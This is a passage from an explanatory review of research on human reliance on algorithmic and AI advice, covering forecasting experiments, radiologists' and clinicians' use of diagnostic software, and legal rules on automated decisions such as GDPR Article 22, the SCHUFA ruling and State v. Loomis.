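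Another explanation is that people judge whatever is unusual more harshly. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had 594 people read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or admissions software on old applications. In every version, the officer or the software missed 16 of the 30 students who had gone on to fail. Participants rated how serious and worrying these errors were on a scale from 1 to 6.

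When the story presented human officers as the normal method, the average rating was 5.01 for the software's mistakes and 4.23 for the officer's. When it presented software as the normal method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mainly because people judged the officer's mistakes more harshly. They judged the software's only slightly less harshly.

Tariq and colleagues also found that the framing had an especially strong effect on which method participants recommended for the future. When algorithms were the norm, some results showed a bias against humans who made mistakes. Participants judged a story and had nothing at stake, but the study is still a reason to be cautious about applying the 2015 results to places where software has since become routine.

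### Permission to change the output

People may reject algorithms partly because they can't correct them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people a little control makes them more willing to use an algorithm. Participants had to predict how high-school students had scored on a mathematics test, and were told that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose between using the model's forecasts and using only their own. The rules for changing the model's forecasts differed between groups. The first experiment had 288 participants and the second had 816.

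| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | – |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 4.7 |
| First | Any change, but only to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
| Second | None | 47% | – |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | 5.0 |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | 2.6 |
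| Second | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | 1.3 |

People were much more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and the amount of change allowed made almost no difference. When they could move a forecast by only two percentiles, which gave them very little influence over it, 68% chose the model, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. People also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to. In the second experiment, their average change was between half and two-thirds of the maximum.

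One experiment provides some of the best evidence that letting people limit their reliance on a model can make them more willing to accept it. Some participants could give the model slightly less weight in every forecast, while others could overrule it on up to half of the forecasts. Both groups were more than twice as likely to accept the model as people who had to follow it completely.

People who could change the forecasts also made smaller errors on average, but mainly because more of them used the model. Their corrections may not have helped. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them, which is a reason to limit adjustments tightly. A two-percentile adjustment can add at most two percentiles to an error, which is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5 percentiles.

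In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than the others, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. People therefore still valued having some control after learning that the model made mistakes. Those who could adjust its forecasts by at most ten percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely, and they made better forecasts in the second round.

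The preference for adjustable forecasts may not be specific to algorithms. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could change them.

Small adjustments are harder to allow for a diagnosis than for a numerical forecast, because a doctor can't slightly change a label such as "refer to an eye care professional". She could slightly adjust an underlying risk score, but this would change the label only for patients near the threshold. A doctor who can overrule a diagnosis is more like the participants who could overrule half of the forecasts, and she may do far more harm than one who slightly adjusts a score. A hospital that let doctors overrule a tool to make it more acceptable to them would still have to check whether their corrections were sound.

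### Advice from language models

Unlike a statistical model, which provides a number, a language model also gives reasons for its answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer an adviser that shares their conclusion or one that shares their reasons. They gave 121 adults in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

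In one dilemma, participants had to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and spending the evening preparing for a work presentation. Suppose a participant's questionnaire showed that she valued caring for others above achievement. One adviser told her to go to the party because it would show that she cared about her friend. Another also told her to go, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay home, arguing that a caring friend should avoid overextending herself.

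When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite conclusion, 31% to the one that matched both, and 29% to the one that matched only their conclusion. One interpretation is that people want advice to show them an alternative they could take seriously. If so, they are treating the adviser as a source of considerations to weigh, since few people would seek a decisive answer from an adviser they expect to disagree with them.

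Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred conclusion from the questionnaire rather than asking what the participant would do. Someone who values kindness may still want to stay at home, and may have liked the third adviser because its advice matched what she wanted. Shared reasons also made no detectable difference between the two advisers that recommended the favoured option, so they can't fully explain why participants liked an adviser.

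Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as screening job applicants or replying to a hostile comment. They could also choose no adviser, and did so 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap between 12% and 38%. In Nickel's terms, many people were willing to consult an adviser to which they would not give discretionary authority.

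In these tasks, participants also no longer preferred an adviser with the opposite conclusion. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from that adviser toward the one that matched participants on both counts. This may be because disagreement that is useful in a conversation becomes a problem once the adviser can act on it. But participants had not seen how any of the advisers would handle the new tasks, which may also have affected their choices.

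People with strong values were more reluctant to use any adviser. In choices about drafting, the third of participants whose values differed least in strength chose no adviser 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the third whose values differed most. The study measured which adviser people would pick, not how far they would have followed its advice.

The wording of a language model's answer can also affect how much people rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that assertive phrasing, citations and a confident tone make an answer seem more authoritative whether or not it is correct. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites an argument by Steyvers and Peters that people depend heavily on verbal signs of doubt, which language models tend not to give. A reader who takes the absence of doubt as evidence that an answer is correct will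 give it too much weight. The models' own confidence figures may not solve this, since Vardi and Sedoc found them an imperfect guide.

Users may do little to test the answers language models give them. De Jong describes work by Fernandes and colleagues in which language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their own accuracy. Most participants relied on single prompts without follow-up questions.

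### Trust and reliance in the same people

Trust was only weakly linked to reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, so a trust questionnaire may not be able to replace many of these experiments. *Algorithm Aversion* provides a larger comparison of the two, because Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the model and in the human forecaster. Confidence in a forecaster is narrower than trust on most philosophical accounts, but it is close to what many trust questionnaires measure.

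Participants tended to bet on whichever they were more confident in, the model or the human. But most of those who were equally confident in both bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's results. The loss of confidence after seeing the model perform explained only part of the drop in its use, because people with the same difference in confidence made different choices depending on whether they had seen the model perform.

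The order of the questions may even have exaggerated the link. Participants rated their confidence after placing their bets, so some may have given ratings that justified those bets.

Reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves. In another of the five experiments, some participants earned their bonus for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual five. They were about as confident in the model as other participants were (2.84 compared with 2.73), but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67) and chose the model less often.

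People also rely on tools for reasons unrelated to confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time, reducing workload and curiosity about what a system can do, and describe the relationship between trust and reliance as non-linear. A tired employee working late might accept an answer she doubts. Some people also think highly of a model but still prefer to decide for themselves, even if they make mistakes.

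In a field study by Kahr and colleagues, cited by de Jong, logistics experts who worked with an AI planning system came to trust it over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance. This fits the accounts in which a person can trust a tool and still limit her reliance on it.

### Attempts to change how people rely on advice

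Researchers have tried several ways to stop people from accepting bad advice. One is cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they can accept a tool's answer, for instance by delaying the answer. Other methods make users commit to their own answer first or show them how uncertain the tool is. De Jong reports that experiments have found that such methods reduce over-reliance and improve decisions, at least within a single session.

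In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing was most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In another, by de Jong and others, participants engaged with the task when they felt able to work it out themselves, but otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people who depend most on the AI.

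In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, one group of participants saw each of the model's forecasts before making their own, and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with nearly 19 for participants who didn't see the model's forecasts. The first group may have stayed closer to the model because its forecast was the first number they saw. The experiment can't show how much the order mattered, because no group made its own forecasts first and then saw the model's.

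A method that makes people accept less advice may also make them reject more good advice. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the experiment on predicting arrests shows no sign that answering before seeing the advice helps people tell good advice from bad.

Explanations can help people accept correct advice, as in the hotel experiment, but a language model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. De Jong warns that such an explanation may make the answer seem more credible and discourage the scrutiny it was supposed to prompt. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people weigh the effort of working through an explanation against the benefit they expect from it.

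With better reliance, people and AI together should in principle outperform either alone, but this usually doesn't happen. De Jong cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, for the finding that many studies saw no such gain, and attributes this partly to people relying on AI in the wrong way. The combination also fell short in four of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

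Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. People who stop and think at a prompt on the first day may click through it without thinking after a month, as happens with computer security warnings. De Jong also worries that professionals who reflect only when software tells them to may lose the habit of reflecting on their own. Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players who received AI feedback is one of the few that follow people for longer. Some players improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with the feedback.

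## How clinicians use diagnostic outputs

Clinicians usually have evidence that the diagnostic tool doesn't have, and they are accountable for the result. Both are reasons to limit their reliance on the tool, and most say they do. Their behaviour is harder to interpret. In two departments of one American hospital, radiologists routinely opened a tool's output and then ignored it. In a large experiment, radiologists gave an algorithm's predictions little weight, but some of those predictions still misled them.

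### One piece of evidence among several

Some rare genetic diseases cause characteristic facial features, and software can compare a patient's photograph with those of people already diagnosed. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 people who develop or work with such software, mostly geneticists or data scientists. Most interviewees saw the software as a supplement to other diagnostic methods. Geneticists also consider other physical features and genetic tests, so a facial match is only a small part of the evidence.

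One clinician compared the software with older instruments. The clinician trusted a stethoscope after using one for nearly 40 years, and trusted an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, if someone experienced had placed the leads. This trust is limited, since the clinician presumably doesn't wonder each time whether the machine works, but knows when not to rely on a recording.

New software has no such history. A data scientist said that hospitals usually run a new diagnostic technology in parallel with the old one until people are ready to switch. The new output does not have to affect treatment during that time, so doctors can learn about its errors before those errors put patients at risk. For facial analysis, doctors can often compare the output with a genetic test.

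The same data scientist expected clinicians to accept the software's output when it fitted their other evidence, and to struggle when it suggested "something completely different". A clinician who counted agreement as support but dismissed every disagreement could only become more confident. In the earlier example, the clinician is right in 70% of cases and the tool in 90%. The two disagree in about a third of cases, and in those her answer is 21% likely to be right. If she dismisses every disagreement, she will be far too confident in all of those cases.

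These interviews date from 2019, and at least one interviewee had never used the software. They are better evidence of what people in the field expected than of what clinicians do.

### More confidence in positive results than in negative ones

Two Danish emergency departments have had software for detecting fractures since 2023 or 2024. It adds a copy of each X-ray to the end of the patient's images, with a red box around any fracture it detects. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed the doctors, nurses and students who read these images before a specialist does. Of the 56 who replied, 38 agreed that they trusted the software to detect fractures correctly. Another eight chose "other" and explained that they trusted it as support but had to compare its result with their own examination of the patient.

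Of 56 respondents, 54 said they felt more confident when the software detected a fracture. Only 32 felt more confident ruling out a fracture when it detected none, and 21 disagreed that a negative result had this effect.

Jul and colleagues find the difference surprising. Developers usually design fracture software to avoid missing fractures, even if this means more false alarms, so a negative result should be especially dependable. But how much a negative result can reassure a clinician also depends on what she already suspects. If a patient's swollen wrist suggests a 60% probability of a fracture, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, a positive result raises the probability to 93%. A negative result lowers it to 14%, so a patient sent home would still have a one in seven chance of having a broken wrist. If the initial probability were only 10%, a negative result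 would lower it to about 1%. Respondents who had a badly injured patient in mind were right to find negative results less conclusive.

Positive results are also easier to check. When the software marks a suspected finding with a red box, the clinician knows where to look, but to check a negative result she has to reread the whole X-ray.

These survey answers could describe either trust with limited reliance or incomplete trust, depending partly on how trust is defined. If trust means reduced checking, as Ferrario and colleagues proposed in 2020, a clinician who compares every output with the patient's symptoms trusts the software only in part. On Nickel's account, she might trust it fully with a narrower question, letting it settle whether the marked spot is a fracture but not whether the rest of the bone is sound. The survey does not show how many respondents let the software settle a question,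 because a clinician can gain confidence from an output without doing so.

Fourteen respondents gave a lack of trust in the output as a reason for sometimes not using the software. Since 46 of the 56 respondents had said that they trusted it, at least as support, four or more of these 14 must have been among them. Some respondents therefore seem to trust the software in general but distrust its output for particular wrists.

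The most common reason for not using the software, given by 21 people, was the wait for its result. The result appeared an average of eight minutes after the X-ray, and sometimes took 23 minutes. By then, a clinician might already have made a decision or asked a senior colleague.

Jul and colleagues also counted the patients whose treatment changed after specialists reviewed the department's X-rays at a later conference. The number did not differ significantly between February 2023, before the software arrived, and the same month in 2024 and 2025. However, the hospital could not tell whether a clinician had used the software for a given patient, so the result could mean either that the software did not help or that clinicians did not use it.

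### What radiologists do when a tool disagrees

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a ten-month observational study of 40 radiologists in three departments of an American teaching hospital. The researchers took notes on more than 1,000 cases. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before they opened the tool's output, which usually differed from it.

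Radiologists who were looking for lung cancer checked the software's marks by zooming in on each marked area, scrolling through the neighbouring images and looking at older scans. One radiologist found three marks on areas he had not flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another put a case aside when the software failed to load, then reluctantly finished her report without it. In her experience, the software occasionally found something real that she had overlooked.

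In the breast-imaging department, radiologists read scans for more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their software marked many harmless calcium deposits, and they usually dismissed its marks after a quick look. They also gave little weight to the absence of marks. One radiologist said that if an area worried her, she could not justify cancelling a biopsy because the software had not marked it. The Danish staff were also reluctant to let a negative result reassure them.

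The third department estimated children's bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth. Radiologists compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The software gave more precise answers, such as 11 years and 8 months, and nobody knew how it arrived at them. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between eight and nine, then saw that the software's answer was close to ten. She compared the X-ray with the book again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

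In discussing this study, Hanhart and Zohar emphasise the amount of other evidence available to the radiologists. This helps to explain what happened in the bone-age department, where there was only one X-ray to re-examine. It explains the breast radiologists' behaviour less well, since they could enlarge the image, compare earlier mammograms and consult the patient's records. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the tool's perceived usefulness also matter. The lung radiologists expected the extra work to help, while the breast radiologists had learned from years of false alarms that it rarely did.

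Lebovitz and colleagues argue that using a tool without questioning its output comes close to automation. That is true when a radiologist accepts an output without thinking about it, but radiologists in these two departments mostly ignored the output and made the decisions themselves. A hospital that measured reliance by how often they opened the results would have wrongly concluded that they relied heavily on the software.

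The study did not measure accuracy or patients' health, so it cannot show which department used its tool best. Ignoring the breast software may sometimes have led to unnecessary tests. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the software had not marked, and a colleague judged the area benign after seeing new images. But one case is little evidence of how often this happened, and nobody followed the patient long enough to be certain that the area was benign.

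### How radiologists combine a prediction with their own reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether an algorithm's predictions make radiologists more accurate. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 former patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the algorithm's predictions, or with both. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

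The radiologists worked in one of three ways:

- A group of 159 read 60 patients once each, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions.
- A group of 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would not remember the earlier predictions.
- A group of 35 read 50 patients without the algorithm, then read them again with its predictions.

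The researchers decided which answers were correct by averaging the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these experts, and it does not measure whether patients would have been better off.

The algorithm had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm never received, reduced their average error by 4%.

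The algorithm did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Their accuracy improved when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, and fell when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The algorithm also helped radiologists when they were unsure, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

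In surveys, Danish staff said they drew little confidence from negative results, but in this experiment the algorithm helped most when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent. Radiologists lowered their estimates after seeing such predictions. This is evidence against a possibility Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists might raise their estimates after seeing a prediction but refuse to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease.

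### Low weight and double counting

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule. They used this equation:

log odds with the prediction = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the prediction + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives both sources full weight, so *b* and *d* are both 1. In the version of the equation that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Radiologists therefore gave the algorithm's evidence much less weight than their own. (These figures measure how strongly each source counts as evidence, so they are not comparable with the weight of advice.)

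The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is a form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

A hypothetical case shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, and the algorithm then gives 30%. On its own, the algorithm's prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 in favor of the finding. If the two sources were independent, she should raise her estimate to 49%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, she would raise it to about 30%.

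If the algorithm's prediction is based only on the shadow that the clinician has already taken into account, it adds no new information, and she should stay at 20%. In that case she has moved too far, even though giving the prediction about a quarter of its apparent weight looks cautious.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving a prediction too little weight does no harm by itself. A radiologist who gives her own evidence full weight, and adjusts her assessment in the right direction but not far enough, will decide at least as well as she would have without the prediction. But if she double-counts evidence that the prediction also reflects, she may adjust in the wrong direction. Giving the prediction less weight reduces that error but does not remove it. To remove it, she would have to know what the prediction adds to what she has already seen, which she can't learn from a bare probability.

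The researchers did not plan this analysis before collecting the data, so it deserves more caution than the main result. In its favour, the best-fitting version reproduced the harm from predictions in the middle of the range, unlike a version in which radiologists merely gave the algorithm too little weight. The pattern is also an average, and 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the algorithm's help.

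The algorithm dates from 2019 and analyses only the X-ray. Giving too little weight to a more accurate algorithm's predictions would be a more serious mistake, but radiologists could still count the same X-ray finding twice, once in their own reading and once in the algorithm's prediction.

### Accepting outputs that are wrong

Medical researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Agarwal and colleagues define it more narrowly, as giving the system more weight than one's own evidence, and they found that the average radiologist gave it less. A tool can still do harm without automation bias in this narrower sense, because its output can mislead someone who gives it little weight.

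Some experiments deliberately show clinicians bad outputs. In the one by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues described earlier, explanations did not undo the harm from a biased model. Other studies have had better results with explanations. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and AI published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 53 included explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, these improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, some formats increased clinicians' mental effort or led to over-reliance. The two groups overlap because a single study can find benefits from one format and harm from another.

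Ten of the reviewed studies reported that clinicians' trust did not match the tool's performance. Some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, while others dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after a few errors, even though the tool was performing as well as expected. Junior doctors and non-specialists may benefit most from a tool but also be most likely to accept its mistakes. Studies that trained clinicians to use a particular tool reported more appropriate reliance, especially among novices.

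Strong and colleagues also note that time pressure can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions. It seems to have had the opposite effect in the breast-imaging department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. Perhaps hurried people do whatever takes the least work, so a radiologist who has already formed an opinion would keep it, while a doctor who sees the output first would accept it. Neither source tests this explanation, but if it is right, the same tool could cause over-reliance in one clinic and under-reliance in another, depending on when its output appears.

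### When the output appears

A diagnostic tool can show its output before or after the clinician has formed an opinion. It can also serve as a second reader, checking for anything the clinician missed, or triage patients, determining which ones the clinician sees first or at all.

When clinicians form an opinion before seeing the tool's output, that opinion is independent of the tool, but they may not then consider the output properly. All three departments in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues used this order, yet only the lung radiologists regularly combined the output with their own judgement. This order also takes time, because clinicians have to reconsider a question they thought they had answered.

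The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also does not show that answering first prevents double counting. The group of 35 always read each X-ray first without the algorithm and then again with its prediction, but the estimates of *b* and *d* combine this group with the one that read the same patients weeks apart. In the group of 35, the effect of the prediction also cannot be separated from the effect of reading the X-ray a second time.

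The safety-net alert in the German breast-screening software appears only after the radiologist has found nothing suspicious, so the software acts as a second reader only where she may have missed a cancer. She doesn't see the many unnecessary marks that the American breast radiologists learned to ignore. The risk is that tagging a mammogram as normal may encourage her to look only briefly at an image that does show cancer.

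In the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, the choice of outcome depended heavily on the tool's purpose. The table gives examples.

| Arrangement | Example | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Non-radiologists reading emergency chest X-rays | Detection of findings, including ones that are easy to overlook |
| Triage | Software that speeds up transfers of stroke patients | Time until the patient left the first hospital; time taken by the transfer |
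| Alerts | Sepsis warnings in the patient's electronic record | How often staff acted on an alert; use of the treatment protocol; deaths, adjusted for risk |
| Screening with a confirmatory test | Stethoscope and ECG software that looks for weak heart function in obstetric patients | Number of cases found, compared with routine care |
| Draft for approval | Software that writes notes in primary care | Time spent on documentation; opinions about rapport with patients |

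The outcomes of different tools cannot be added together. Transferring a stroke patient sooner may prevent disability, but only if the receiving hospital can treat her promptly. Detecting more abnormalities on X-rays may help patients or lead to unnecessary tests. When software drafts notes, the clinician's task is to check and correct them, so the main danger is that she will approve them without reading them carefully.

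Of the 140 studies, 121 reported benefits, but Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of how well the tools work. Many of the studies took place in controlled settings and measured performance on a task rather than patient outcomes. Of the 88 studies on diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those also reported how the AI performed alone. In the other 31, clinicians who improved with the tool might still have done worse than the tool by itself.

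Of the 57 studies in the review that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own ratings and only 17 observed their behaviour. Strong and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not show how far, or in which direction, clinicians' stated trust differs from their behaviour.

### Dividing the cases

It may be better not to show radiologists an algorithm's prediction if they combine it badly with their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for each case: the algorithm decides alone, the radiologist decides without seeing the prediction, or the radiologist decides with it. The best option depended on the prediction, the harm of a wrong decision and the cost of the radiologist's time. Showing the radiologist the prediction was rarely the best option, and for most patients it was best to let either the algorithm or the radiologist decide alone.

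This conclusion depends on the mistakes that radiologists made in the experiment. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to automate the cases in which the algorithm was very confident and show radiologists its predictions in the rest. Agarwal and colleagues therefore present better training as an alternative to dividing the cases.

The calculation assigns each finding separately, but a radiologist checks an X-ray for everything that might be wrong with the patient. Letting software decide whether the heart looks abnormal saves little time if she still has to open the image to examine the lungs, and she will almost certainly see the heart when she does.

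Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for a clearer division of work between AI and radiologists. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar as saying that medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, the two propose three arrangements. In the first, AI does preparatory work, such as collecting relevant facts from the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist makes the diagnosis, then AI drafts the report. In the third, AI handles routine cases alone and passes ambiguous or critical ones to a radiologist.

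The experiment offers some support for using software to find relevant clinical history in a patient's notes, since the history made radiologists more accurate and the algorithm's predictions did not. A cough recorded in the notes, for example, is evidence that is not in the X-ray, so the radiologist has less reason to worry about counting the same evidence twice. However, she has to rely on the software not to omit anything important.

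Allocating whole cases is closer to the calculated best approach, but it depends on the software's ability to recognise routine cases. Software that errs on the side of caution, like the chest X-ray tool tested on Finnish images, will still pass many normal cases to physicians.

Rajpurkar warns in Radiology Today that the evidence on clinicians' biases comes from fairly narrow tools. He suggests that systems that detect many conditions at once might change how doctors and AI work together, but says nobody yet knows whether they will. His company makes such a system, so he has an interest in the answer.

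## Legal rules on tools that advise and tools that decide

Rajpurkar and Topol propose that software handle routine scans alone and radiologists decide the difficult ones. The law often treats these two arrangements differently. In the EU, a decision made without a human is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the United States, some medical software is not regulated because it only advises. Courts and regulators therefore need to determine whether an output informed a decision or made it. Some check for a human signature, some consider how much the output influenced the result, and some examine whether the user could review the output.

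### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

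The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, this would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. European regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which call for oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

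The UK put a similar idea into statute in 2025, when an Act replaced its version of Article 22. Under the new *Automated individual decision-making* provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The bank employee's click would probably not count as meaningful involvement, but the phrase doesn't specify how much more she would have to do.

### When a score is itself a decision

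SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in December 2023. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The dispute was about whether a score could be a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough to meet the third condition.

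In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The main reason, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them if only the bank's final step counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the credit agency that knew how the score was calculated, claimed to have made no decision, and the bank that made the decision generally couldn't explain the score.

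The court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so it didn't have to examine how loan officers worked. The ruling also makes an agency's legal position depend on how much its customers rely on the score, which the agency may not know. The same score could be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

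Similar reasoning might apply to diagnosis. If a clinic's rule is to refer every patient IDx-DR flags, the doctor's signature on the referral may have no more legal significance than the bank's final step did.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use. For example, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it.

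Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. By March 2026 a draft compromise appeared to have dropped the restructuring, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a second draft that keeps the prohibition but preserves the Commission's point about contracts in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation.

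The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that, as of 24 November, talks were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The recital would affect when a lender may automate a decision, but not whether a decision counts as automated, which was the issue in the SCHUFA case.

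### Risk scores in sentencing

American courts have faced a similar question about judges. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending, and he scored high on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The judge mentioned the scores and sent Loomis to prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process.

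The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but that the score may not be "determinative". According to the court's list of permitted uses, quoted by eDiscovery Daily Blog, a score can help a judge decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for probation. A judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes that an offender can't be supervised safely in the community has nearly decided to imprison him.

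"Determinative" is also ambiguous. The court was satisfied because "other independent factors" supported the judge's conclusion, and the judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. If so, the scores were not even pivotal. But suppose a judge is torn between probation and prison, and a high score leads her to choose prison. That score is pivotal without being decisive, and the opinion is unclear on whether this is allowed. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could prevent it. He told ProPublica, in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that other things being equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely.

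Two justices in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* wrote separately about how to enforce the limit. One of them, Chief Justice Roggensack, insisted that a court may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and complained that the majority used the words interchangeably. Her distinction works only if "rely" means something like "treat as decisive", because in the broader sense a judge relies on a score if it affects her decision at all.

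In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record, covering the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. The majority required only a written warning about the tool's limitations in any report that contains its scores. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, is sceptical about this remedy. A judge who reads that a score has limitations still doesn't know how far to discount it.

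### Clinical software that a doctor can review

The US rule for medical software depends on what the product is for. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Lawyers call these products "non-device" software, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA regulates the rest as devices.

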